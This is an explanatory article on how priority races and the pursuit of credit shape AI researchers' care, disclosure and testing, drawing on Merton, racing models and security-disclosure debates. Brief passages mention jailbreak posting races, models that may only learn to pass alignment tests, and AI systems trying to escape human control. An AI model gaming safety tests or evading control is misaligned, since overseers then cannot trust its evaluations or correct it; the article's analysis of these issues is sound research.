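# How prestige and priority races among researchers shape AI safety behaviour

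## How science gives credit and how AI research adopted the system

In science, priority means being the first to make a finding public. By long custom, whoever has priority gets all or most of the credit for a discovery. Sociologists call this custom the priority rule. In a priority race, several people or teams pursue the same result and each wants to be first. A researcher scoops a rival by publishing before the rival does. Artificial intelligence (AI) research adopted the priority rule from the older sciences. Hobbyists who modify or attack AI models follow a looser version of it on social media and code-sharing sites.

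People who compete for credit in AI also decide how thoroughly to test a system before release, and whether to publish a model or technique that someone could misuse. These decisions are part of AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and observers disagree about how the competition affects them. Some think racing for credit makes researchers less careful. Others think researchers are careful because they have a reputation to lose, and still others think credit matters little compared with money, curiosity or conviction. The dispute draws on ideas that the American sociologist Robert Merton set out in 1957.

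### Why scientists fight over who was first

The philosophers Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, trace the priority rule to a puzzle in Merton's 1957 paper about why dignified, reserved people fought so hard over who had found something first. Merton started from the fact that scientists have almost nothing to sell. They can't charge others for using a law of nature, and once a finding is in print anyone may use it. The discoverer keeps the acknowledgement of having found it. Because science prizes originality above nearly everything else, recognition for originality became the scientist's reward, and a rival's claim to the same discovery feels like theft. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton described the paradox that scientists establish private property in a finding by giving its substance away.

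In the seventeenth century, many scientists kept their results secret, and the chemist Robert Boyle complained of "philosophical robbery" by people who had seen his unpublished manuscripts. *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (Merton, 1970) describes how Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, offered these scientists very fast publication, which would put their priority on record. From the start, then, credit for being first gave scientists a reason to share their results and to do so quickly.

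The rewards range from having one's name on a theorem to prizes, seats in academies and a place in the history books. Rubin and Schneider distinguish credit from prestige. A scientist gives credit by connecting a name with a particular piece of work, for instance by citing it. Prestige is the lasting standing that builds up once enough people have done so. No central body awards it, and the person who was first can go without it. James Sakoda published a checkerboard model of racial segregation, which dated back to dissertation work twenty years earlier, one issue before Thomas Schelling published a simpler one in the same journal. Social scientists still call it the Schelling model. One reason seems to be that Schelling went on to write an accessible book.

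A system that rewards only originality fails in predictable ways. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, lists secrecy in the early stages of a project, violent quarrels over priority, and premature papers meant to stake a claim. The 1957 paper had also listed plagiarism, false accusations of plagiarism and, rarely, invented data. Merton regarded secrecy, quarrels and premature papers as "normal responses to a badly integrated institution", which ordinary people would produce under the same pressure. His favourite example was Isaac Newton. As president of the Royal Society, Newton appointed a committee to judge whether he or Gottfried Leibniz had invented the calculus, packed it with supporters, and anonymously wrote the preface to its second published report. Merton blamed the value that science put on originality more than any weakness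 in Newton. The story fits that explanation but hardly proves it, because Newton also quarrelled over many other things.

It is hard to learn how much scientists care about credit by asking them. In one survey, eminent American scientists named rivalry as their most common motive after personal curiosity. But scientists are also expected to be humble, and Merton thought this made them play down their interest in priority. His rule of thumb was that when a biographer says a scientist cared nothing for priority, readers can expect a priority dispute a few pages later. For example, Ernest Jones, Sigmund Freud's biographer, wrote that questions of priority bored Freud, but Merton and a colleague, Elinor Barber, found more than 150 occasions on which Freud had shown an interest in them. AI researchers and hobbyists may also understate their interest in credit when they explain their motives.

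### Multiple discovery and the race

A multiple discovery occurs when two or more people reach the same result independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 examples. Merton and others favoured the explanation that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are looking at the same problem. Anyone close to a result therefore has reason to think that somebody else is close too, and under the priority rule this makes research a race. The mathematician Norbert Wiener knew that Georges Bouligand was working on the same questions in potential theory, so he hurried a short note into print. He found that Bouligand had lodged his results with the French Academy one day earlier.

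Freud worked both with and without rivals. He pressed his reluctant colleague Josef Breuer to publish early because Pierre Janet had begun to anticipate their results. He recalled that when he worked on ideas nobody else was pursuing, "there was nothing to hustle me", and his publications could lag far behind his knowledge because he had no priority to defend. This is one man's recollection, but it points to the presence of a rival as the cause of haste. Around 1828, followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon were already complaining that fear of a competitor made scientists do in haste and isolation work that called for deliberation.

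Competition for priority also has defenders. Merton argued that having several teams on one hard problem is seldom a waste, because the duplication raises the chance that someone solves it, helps to confirm the answer, and makes other scientists more likely to notice. The philosopher Michael Strevens made a related argument in 2003. If only the first team gets credit, scientists have to weigh the odds that an approach will work against the number of people already trying it, and some will do better to pick a less promising approach with fewer rivals. The rule therefore spreads talent across several approaches. Rubin and Schneider object that this treats all research as a contest in which a referee gives the winner all the credit, whereas many scientists credit whoever they happened to hear of. Later measurements in biology also suggest that the loser of a race keeps a substantial share of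 the credit.

Open disputes over priority became rarer over time. Merton and Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries and found that scientists had strenuously contested 92% of those made before 1700, 72% in the eighteenth century, 59% in the later nineteenth and 33% in the first half of the twentieth. Merton attributed the decline to scientists learning to expect parallel discoveries and no longer assuming that a rival had stolen from them. But the figures only count disputes after a discovery was made, and scientists who expect rivals may hurry more even if they quarrel less.

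### Why known names get more

Eminent scientists tend to receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Merton named this the "Matthew effect" in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after the verse in Matthew's gospel about those who have receiving more. He drew largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who said it happened mainly when a famous and an obscure scientist wrote a paper together or made the same discovery separately. Merton gave their testimony extra weight because they had benefited from the effect.

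Merton reports citation counts that come closer to a measurement. The biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby wrote two papers as equal partners, published them back to back in one issue of a journal, and swapped the order of their names. Lewontin was much better known to the papers' readers. The paper that listed him first drew about 525 citations, and the one that listed Hubby first drew about 310. Both men attributed the gap to the Matthew effect. The comparison is not clean, because Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it, which readers may have found more useful.

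Scientists are also more likely to read work by famous colleagues. Merton cites a finding that any one chemist read only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and one laureate worried that a student's paper might find no readers without a senior name on it. Recognition then brings better facilities, which make further discoveries easier. In many disciplines, about 5 or 6% of the scientists who publish produce about half of the papers. These advantages could explain part of that concentration, as could unequal talent. A newcomer who makes a discovery first may still lose most of the credit to a famous rival who makes it at about the same time.

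### The AI version

AI researchers publish mainly through conferences. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, describes this system, drawing on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021. The most prestigious general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit papers of about eight pages, and other researchers review them for scientific merit. The first author listed is often a junior researcher who did most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. Many authors also post their papers on arXiv, a public archive for preprints, which are papers that have not yet been reviewed. Preprints are dated, so researchers can use them to establish priority, as they once used Oldenburg's records, without waiting for a journal.

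Nobody owns the ideas in a published paper, and its authors can demand only a citation, which is a modern example of Merton's paradox. Citations and conference acceptances still matter a great deal to researchers' careers. Research job advertisements often ask for first-author papers at leading conferences, and universities and company laboratories consider publications when deciding on promotions.

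AI researchers also compete on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as reading comprehension questions, used to compare models by score. A paper that reports a new record can easily claim to be novel. With public benchmarks, common datasets and shared submission deadlines, many researchers work on the same problems with the same tools. These conditions are close to those under which Merton expected several people to make the same discovery independently, so AI researchers probably often feel that a rival is close behind.

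AI differs from the older sciences in one respect, which is that researchers may publish a working system as well as a description of it. As Shevlane explains, the field expected authors to upload their code and often the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces, so that others could check the results and build on them. Reviewers viewed papers that did so favourably. Anyone else could also download the model and use it for any purpose. Risks to society had no particular role in this system, apart from an ethics review that NeurIPS introduced in 2020. OpenAI departed from custom in 2019 when it held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. The leading companies have since become much more secretive about how they build their strongest models, so prompt and full disclosure is now more typical of universities and smaller laboratories.

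### Credit among hobbyists

People outside universities and companies have their own public measures of popularity. GitHub, where programmers share code, shows how many users have starred a project. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter), displays downloads and likes. Reddit counts upvotes, and X counts followers. These numbers change by the hour without approval from a reviewer or hiring committee, and people can accumulate them under a pseudonym as well as under a real name. Sites that rank posts or models by popularity probably produce a Matthew effect of their own, because they show newcomers what is already popular.

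Hobbyists have priority races as well. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and the first person to post one for a new model can claim credit for it. Everyone gets access at about the same time and many try the same tricks, so several people may well succeed within hours of one another. The time of the post then settles who was first. The reward is mostly attention, although gaining followers can later lead to paid work.

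### Credit, money and market lead

A successful release may bring credit, money and a market lead at once, so it is hard to tell what its makers wanted. Credit goes to a named person or team for a particular piece of work, and they normally have to disclose something to get it, but people can earn money from work they keep secret. A company has a market lead when its product is better or earlier than its competitors' products, and publishing the method behind the product tends to reduce that lead. An engineer who publishes a new training technique therefore gains credit, while the employer may lose part of its lead. A company that rushes out a model to spoil a competitor's launch is racing for the market, even if none of its researchers cares who gets credit.

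Publishing papers helps researchers get jobs and salaries, and a company can use its researchers' prestige to recruit and advertise. Google had 178 papers at NeurIPS in 2020, more than any university group. Shevlane admitted to having no strong answer for why technology companies paid for so much open research, but listed several possible reasons. Companies may have wanted prestige and marketing, found in-house experts useful, used some of the models in products, been waiting for AI to become more profitable, or had leaders who were sincerely interested in the research.

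### What counts as safety behaviour

Safety behaviour has three parts: the care people take before release, their choice of what to publish, and the weight they give to possible harm. Care includes checking results, testing for dangerous capabilities (abilities that would materially help someone cause serious harm), and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually for the defender's benefit. Corner-cutting means skipping or shortening these checks to finish sooner. Researchers can publish anything from a bare description of a result to the complete model, or from a warning that a jailbreak exists to its exact wording. The weight people give to harm is an attitude that outsiders can only infer from words and conduct.

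Someone can do well on one of these and badly on another. A team may test a model for months and then post the weights for everyone. A hobbyist may publish a working jailbreak within the hour because they are concerned about harm and believe that only exposure gets companies to fix anything. Competition also affects these differently. A priority race pushes researchers to be less careful because checking takes time, but a researcher with no known rival may still publish something dangerous for the credit.

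## The view that racing for credit makes people less careful

Charles Darwin objected to the custom of naming a species after its first discoverer because it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". A naturalist could claim a species with a description of two or three words. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites Darwin's complaint and models it mathematically, and other researchers have built similar models of companies racing to develop AI. The people in these models want credit or profit and know that a rival may get there first, but they aren't lazy or malicious. The modellers work out how much care such people would take. Because the results are deduced from assumptions, they can show how racing might erode care but not how often it does.

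### Deciding when to stop

Hill and Stein imagine two scientists working separately on the same problem. Neither knows whether the other has started or how far the other has got. Each decides how many months to spend before publishing. Every extra month improves the result, but by less than the one before. Whoever publishes first gets a larger share of the credit.

A scientist with no rival stops working on a project when its quality is growing, in percentage terms, no faster than her discount rate, the rate at which a reward loses value by arriving later. If she might have a rival, she stops sooner, while the work is still improving quickly, because the rival could publish while she keeps working. Hill and Stein prove that she rushes most when the winner takes nearly all the credit, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, or when a rival is very likely to exist. If first and second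 place earn the same credit, she works at the pace she would have chosen alone.

A simplified example, with invented numbers and no discounting, shows the size of the effect. Suppose a project's quality after m months is 1 − e^(−m/4), so that it reaches 63% of its potential after four months and 95% after twelve. The chance that no rival has published by then is e^(−hm), where h is the monthly risk of losing the race, and the loser gets nothing. The scientist wants to maximize quality multiplied by her chance of being first. She should stop when another week would raise quality by the same proportion as it lowers that chance. At that point, quality equals 1/(1 + 4h).

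| Monthly risk of losing the race (h) | Runner-up's share of the credit | Months worked | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 7.2 | 83% |
| 0.25 | none | 2.8 | 50% |
| 0.25 | one fifth | 3.9 | 62.5% |

The scientist who stops at 50% is behaving sensibly. If she took the full 7.2 months in the crowded field, a rival would beat her five times out of six, and her expected credit would fall from 0.25 to 0.14 of what a perfect, unbeaten result would earn. Giving runners-up a little credit would reduce how much she loses by taking longer, which is the idea behind proposals to do so.

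The example treats the rival's speed as fixed. In Hill and Stein's full model, the rival makes the same calculation, so both scientists hurry and each still wins half of the races they both enter. Someone who cared only about the discovery, not who made it, would have both work at the slower pace of a scientist with no rival. That pace already accounts for the value of having the result sooner, because this person discounts delay at the same rate as the scientists.

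In Hill and Stein's model, scientists rush important projects because larger rewards attract more competition. Scientists invest more to get started on a promising problem, so each has more reason to expect a rival and stops work sooner. The size of the reward doesn't otherwise affect when they stop, because it is larger for slow and fast scientists alike. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their hastiest work on the questions their field considers most important, a prediction Hill and Stein went on to test on protein structures.

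AI companies do join such races. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. This fits the prediction that promising problems attract rivals, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's mathematicians checked their work less.

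### When the winner's mistake ruins everyone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates Hill and Stein's work, models a race in which haste can cause a disaster rather than a mediocre paper. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds. If the project fails, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

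Two other numbers matter: how widely teams' capabilities vary compared with what a team can gain by dropping its precautions, and "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to a rival who succeeds. At zero enmity, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and no team cuts safety. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A researcher who cares only about credit and gets none for coming second is in much the same position as a team with an enmity of 1.

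Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that slightly lowers its safety becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. With n teams, enmity e and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, the two effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), or at complete safety if that is more than 1. Each added team lowers the balance point, because a team that is unlikely to win has little to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

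The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the range of capabilities is twice the gain from dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that the danger rose when teams knew their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut safety until the rival would gain nothing by cutting further. Teams that know neither cannot respond in these ways. When teams know only their own capability, more competitors sometimes reduce the danger, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field. With an enmity of one half and capabilities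 spread twice as widely again, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

The result about knowledge depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck, so that a weaker competitor might still come first. In this version, competitors who learn that they are far apart relax, and those who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. The relaxing effect is usually stronger, so openness about capabilities lowers the risk compared with each side knowing only its own, except when a small lead is nearly decisive. Albert Einstein's regret fits this version better, since he said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb.

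Small leads often do decide priority races; Wiener lost his by a single day. In such races, knowing that a rival is close probably makes the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues concluded. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. These races become more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter. They seem closer to ordinary AI research, where the team that comes second usually releases its model as well.

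The trade-off between safety and speed is an assumption in both of these models. In each, a team loses one unit of performance for every unit of safety it adds, whatever the precaution.

### How much of the haste comes from the contest

A company may hurry because it wants to come first, because it wants its profits sooner, or because it expects others to bear much of the damage if something goes wrong. Gan (2026) tried to separate these pressures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model in which three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins an extra commercial prize,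 and each month of head start improves a company's odds of winning it.

Delay can make development safer because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, before a company would accept it. If a common rule bound all three companies, they would need a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, just enough to compensate them for getting their profits later. A company deciding alone would need another 0.50 points because it bears only a third of the hazard it creates. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

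In the model, the racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance would fall to 12% even without a common rule, achieving about 91% of the reduction the rule would bring.

That figure depends on the order of the calculation, because the two pressures multiply. A company that bears a third of the danger it creates will give up the same advantage over its rivals only for three times as much hazard reduction. If Gan first makes each company bear all the danger it creates, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% over both orders.

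These numbers depend heavily on uncertain assumptions. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25% instead, the contest's average share drops to 44%. Gan also assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to capability research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The 7.5 points are the remainder needed to explain that choice after counting the other two pressures. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, there is no remainder, because the other two pressures are enough to make companies devote more than half. Surveys of AI researchers have produced median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those aren't specifically about a full-speed race.

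The direction of some other results is easier to trust. With two companies, the share of computing power spent on capability research falls from 50% to 11%, and with four it rises to 95%, the most the model allows. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. One company's restraint achieves little in Gan's model. If one slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. When safety research becomes more productive, companies also go faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

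The prize in Gan's model is commercial leadership, so these results don't measure the effect of competing for credit. Credit should have a similar effect to the extent that it also goes to whoever arrives first, but that effect could be much stronger or weaker. In Gan's model, companies that publish every finding immediately slow to the cooperative pace, because none of them can get ahead. Under the priority rule, however, people win credit by publishing, so open research could end the race for the market while the race for credit continues or even intensifies.

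### From poor work to harm

Haste endangers the public only when researchers save time on the checks that would have caught the danger, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, and the flaw reaches people before anyone corrects it. In structural biology, a poor protein structure mostly wastes other biologists' time and money, because someone later repeats the experiment and recovers most of the lost quality. Correction is harder in AI when a team has released an open-weight model, because the team can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

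The harm also has to fall largely on outsiders. In the example of the lone scientist, raising the monthly risk of losing from 0.05 to 0.25 triples the shortfall in quality, from 17% to 50%. If each point of shortfall does a fixed amount of damage to the public, the damage triples too. The scientist doesn't take that damage into account, so she would stop at the same moment whether her errors wasted a colleague's afternoon or helped someone make a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a Soviet weapons laboratory that released anthrax and killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk, who had no part in the arms race.

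Racers might slow down if they had to bear a large share of the harm from a disaster themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. In their main analysis, racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low. When the hazard is moderate, the firms may either race or hold back, and when it is high enough, racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

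In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to one another, and they cut safety even though they would also lose everything in a disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond a certain number of competitors, firms race even when the expected value of winning is negative. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that hanging back and letting the leader make the mistakes, the usual advice in a risky race, doesn't protect the second-placed firm if the leader's mistake ruins them both.

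People racing for credit probably have even less reason for restraint than these models suggest. In Gan's model, each company bears a third of the danger, and neither that model nor Fudenberg and Koh's includes losses to anyone except the firms. An academic or a pseudonymous hobbyist who releases something dangerous may bear almost none of the harm, unless the release damages their reputation or breaks the law. This is an inference from the models, and it assumes that people care only about their own reward.

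Racing can also discourage developers from warning people about dangers. Ding considers a laboratory that finds verified evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning would let others patch their software, but it would also suggest that the laboratory's project is advanced, because dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects. A competitor may believe the warning and still speed up because it concludes that it is falling behind. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often.

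Ding concludes that voluntary warnings reduce the overall danger when a laboratory's only reward for issuing them is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory will issue a warning only if it does more to protect against an accident than to speed up a rival. Outside rewards can change this, because they may give a laboratory a reason to issue warnings that speed up its rival more than they protect anyone. Prestige for discovering an alarming capability could presumably be such a reward, although Ding doesn't discuss it.

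### Does safety work slow anyone down?

The argument holds only if being careful takes time or reduces performance. In AI it often does, but not always. Making a model safer can make it less useful, a loss researchers call a "safety tax" or "alignment tax". If the tax is zero, a racing team has no reason to skip safety work, and if the work also improves the product, the team has a reason to do more of it.

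Reinforcement learning from human feedback seems to have passed that test. It trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and developers use it both to make models more helpful and to make them refuse harmful requests. *alignment can be the clean energy of ai* notes that nearly all the major companies racing to build advanced AI use this method or a variant of it, and compares it to solar power that has become cheaper than coal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes another inexpensive approach, which adds synthetic text to a model's training data. This improved the model's alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities, and it needed no new algorithm or architecture.

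Other methods do make models less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The model lost more of its general ability as it became safer. Later methods reduced the loss without eliminating it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) considers several kinds of evidence and concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together, instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

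Most of this evidence concerns how well the finished model performs, whereas the racing models are about time. A method that doesn't reduce performance may still take weeks to test, and some checks can't be sped up much. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers test a new model for a fixed period before using it internally, starting at ten days and possibly rising to ninety. Each day of delay would matter to a team in a close race. One reason for the fixed period is that more capable models have problems that short tests tend to miss, such as those that appear when many copies work together or when a model works on a long task.

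The argument applies mainly to slow checks for rare or hidden dangers. Competition threatens these checks because customers and reviewers seldom notice them, yet they matter most if one failure could hurt many people. Competition should do little harm to safety work that makes a model more pleasant or reliable to use, and may even encourage it.

### When failure costs the winner its credit

A researcher who wins a race with a faulty result may not keep the credit for long. Suppose the lone scientist in the example can lose all her credit after publication, with a probability equal to the shortfall in quality, so that a result of 70% quality has a 30% chance of disgrace. Her best stopping point now gives quality 1/(1 + 2h). At a monthly risk of 0.25, she works for 4.4 months instead of 2.8, and quality rises from 50% to 67%. Fear of exposure makes her more careful, but her work is still worse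 than the 83% she produced in the quieter field without that fear.

The improvement disappears if nobody finds the flaw before she collects her prize. Some AI failures are highly visible. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which their models misbehaved. The visible failures clearly affected them, whether through embarrassment, fear of regulation or concern about the danger itself.

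But Cotra also points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to pass. A team that skimps on this work may look as careful as one that doesn't, at least until something goes wrong, so the threat of disgrace protects least against the dangers that are hardest to measure.

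## Two rival views: credit as a safeguard, and credit as a minor motive

Some people see the same reward system as a safeguard. To get credit for a discovery, researchers have to show it to people who can find fault with it, some of whom would earn credit for doing so. Researchers known for recklessness may also lose their colleagues' trust. Others doubt that credit does much harm or good, because they think people who build AI act mostly for other reasons.

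### Disclosure and the spread of effort

Hugh Zhang, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued for disclosure in a 2019 essay, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, because published code lets other researchers check extraordinary claims. He wrote that people believed OpenAI's results without checking because the company had built its reputation on earlier work it had released openly. On this view, the wish for credit exposes AI developers to criticism they might otherwise avoid.

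Credit may also direct people to problems that others neglect. Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that it gives some scientists a reason to avoid the most crowded research programme (an approach to a shared goal). Drawing on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, Romero (2017) explains in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that scientists who cared only about the truth would all join the programme most likely to work.

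Rubin and Schneider give formulas that can be applied to a case in which a hundred scientists choose between two programmes. With n members, the stronger programme succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) and the weaker one with probability n/(n + 50). In the table, members of a programme share its credit equally and, if both programmes succeed, each programme is equally likely to be first.

| What scientists want | Members of stronger programme | Members of weaker programme | Chance that both fail |
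|---|---|---|---|
| To join the likelier success | 100 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Credit, which every successful programme earns | 70 | 30 | 7.8% |
| Credit, which only the first success earns | 90 | 10 | 8.3% |

Strevens argued that rewarding only the first success is efficient because a second success adds little, so more researchers should back the stronger approach. In this example the rule sends too many researchers to the stronger approach, but the result is still better than if nobody cared about credit. Rubin and Schneider also simulated a community that started with the best division, 70 to 30. Its members then chose programmes partly by how often people from their own social group had recently received credit there, and the community quickly drifted away from that division.

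None of these models includes safety. If the argument carries over to AI, the wish for credit should lead some researchers to leave crowded problems for neglected ones, possibly including safety problems. With fewer rivals, they would also have less reason to hurry.

### The case for publicity in computer security

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2007) observed that a flaw hurts a software company's customers much more than it hurts the company. The company therefore treats the flaw as a public relations problem and will fix it only if the publicity is bad enough.

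Schneier supported this with a short history. At first, researchers reported flaws privately, and companies ignored the reports or even threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and companies called the flaws "theoretical". Companies began fixing flaws routinely only after researchers published the full details. Some companies and researchers later agreed on "responsible disclosure", in which the researcher gives the company time to fix the flaw before publishing. Schneier approved, but thought it would work only as long as companies knew that publication would follow.

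In *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, Marcus Ranum (2007), who had built early firewalls, replied that researchers who published flaws were "just playing for your two minutes of fame". Ranum saw no sign after ten years that software had become safer. New vulnerabilities seemed to appear at a constant rate, and some researchers were selling attacks to whoever paid most. In an earlier piece for ZDNet, a member of the hacker group L0pht who used the name Weld Pond had described software companies more favourably, saying that Microsoft and Lotus had lately been fixing flaws within two weeks of Weld Pond reporting them.

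Ranum and Weld Pond may both have been right, because companies can fix known flaws faster while shipping as many new ones as before. Both relied on their own experience, and neither could observe what would have happened without disclosure. Ranum's complaint about fame does little to weaken Schneier's argument, because if publicity gets a flaw fixed, it does so whether the researcher wanted to protect the public or become famous.

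Whether AI researchers can borrow this argument depends on how easily someone can fix the problem they reveal. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that programmers can often repair software within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding software flaws themselves, so secrecy protects less. By contrast, there was no cheap and complete remedy when a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

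Many misuses of AI resemble the lock problem because they exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. People can't easily stop trusting familiar voices, and a system that detected fakes might have to monitor everyone's calls. Zhang was more hopeful, arguing that Photoshop did little damage because everyone learned that photographs could be fake, and that publicity could make people equally sceptical of artificial text and speech. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information too.

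Zhang, Shevlane and Dafoe agree about the worst cases. Zhang accepted that sufficiently dangerous physical technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, should never be easy to obtain, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. The case for publicity therefore seems strongest for a flaw in a chatbot that one company runs and can fix for everyone, and weakest for a dangerous capability that has no good defence.

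AI has also made it harder to give defenders a head start. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (2026) describes Dirty Frag, a vulnerability in the Linux operating system. Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered it, had agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days so that they could prepare fixes. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a fix ready, and Microsoft confirmed within a day that attackers were using the flaw.

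People who find flaws in AI systems often don't know where to report them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems and draws on consultations with 49 experts. Many AI researchers were unaware of the official channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and many people simply posted jailbreaks on social media. Nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure, so someone who reports a flaw through them can often claim public credit. A desire for credit may explain some of the social media posts, but confusion about where to send a report probably explains others.

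### Who gets credit for checking?

The safeguard argument depends on people looking for mistakes, and Romero's main objection is that scientists gain little by doing so. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. In one, participants were better at remembering words that they would practise only after the test. Other psychologists repeated the work in three laboratories and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem's paper rejected theirs because it didn't accept direct replications, which repeat an experiment as exactly as possible. Direct replications make up less than 1% of published findings in the social sciences.

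Researchers may not lose much credit for their mistakes either. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with 11% of them. Other researchers had cited the studies Amgen couldn't repeat about as often as the ones it could. A model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath suggests why the threat of exposure may be too weak. As ZNetwork's *The Inevitable Evolution of Bad Science* explains, laboratories in the model suffered a large loss of reputation when someone failed to replicate their work. Careless laboratories still prospered because there were far more results than anyone could check.

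*Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* (Heesen, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show how much depends on the quality of the checking. In the model, a scientist chooses a reliability p, the probability that a result will hold up. More reliable work takes longer, and in Heesen's illustration the number of studies the scientist finishes in a given time is proportional to 1 − p².

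Suppose reviewers accept every sound paper and reject every unsound one. The scientist's credit is then proportional to p(1 − p²), which is highest when reliability, p, is 58%. That level is also best for society, since slower work would mean fewer discoveries. Now suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers accept half of the unsound papers and that these earn as much credit as sound ones. Credit is then proportional to [p + ½(1 − p)](1 − p²), and the scientist earns the most by lowering reliability to 33%. If each published error also did as much harm as a sound result did good, the best level for society would rise to 70%, but the scientist would still choose 33%.

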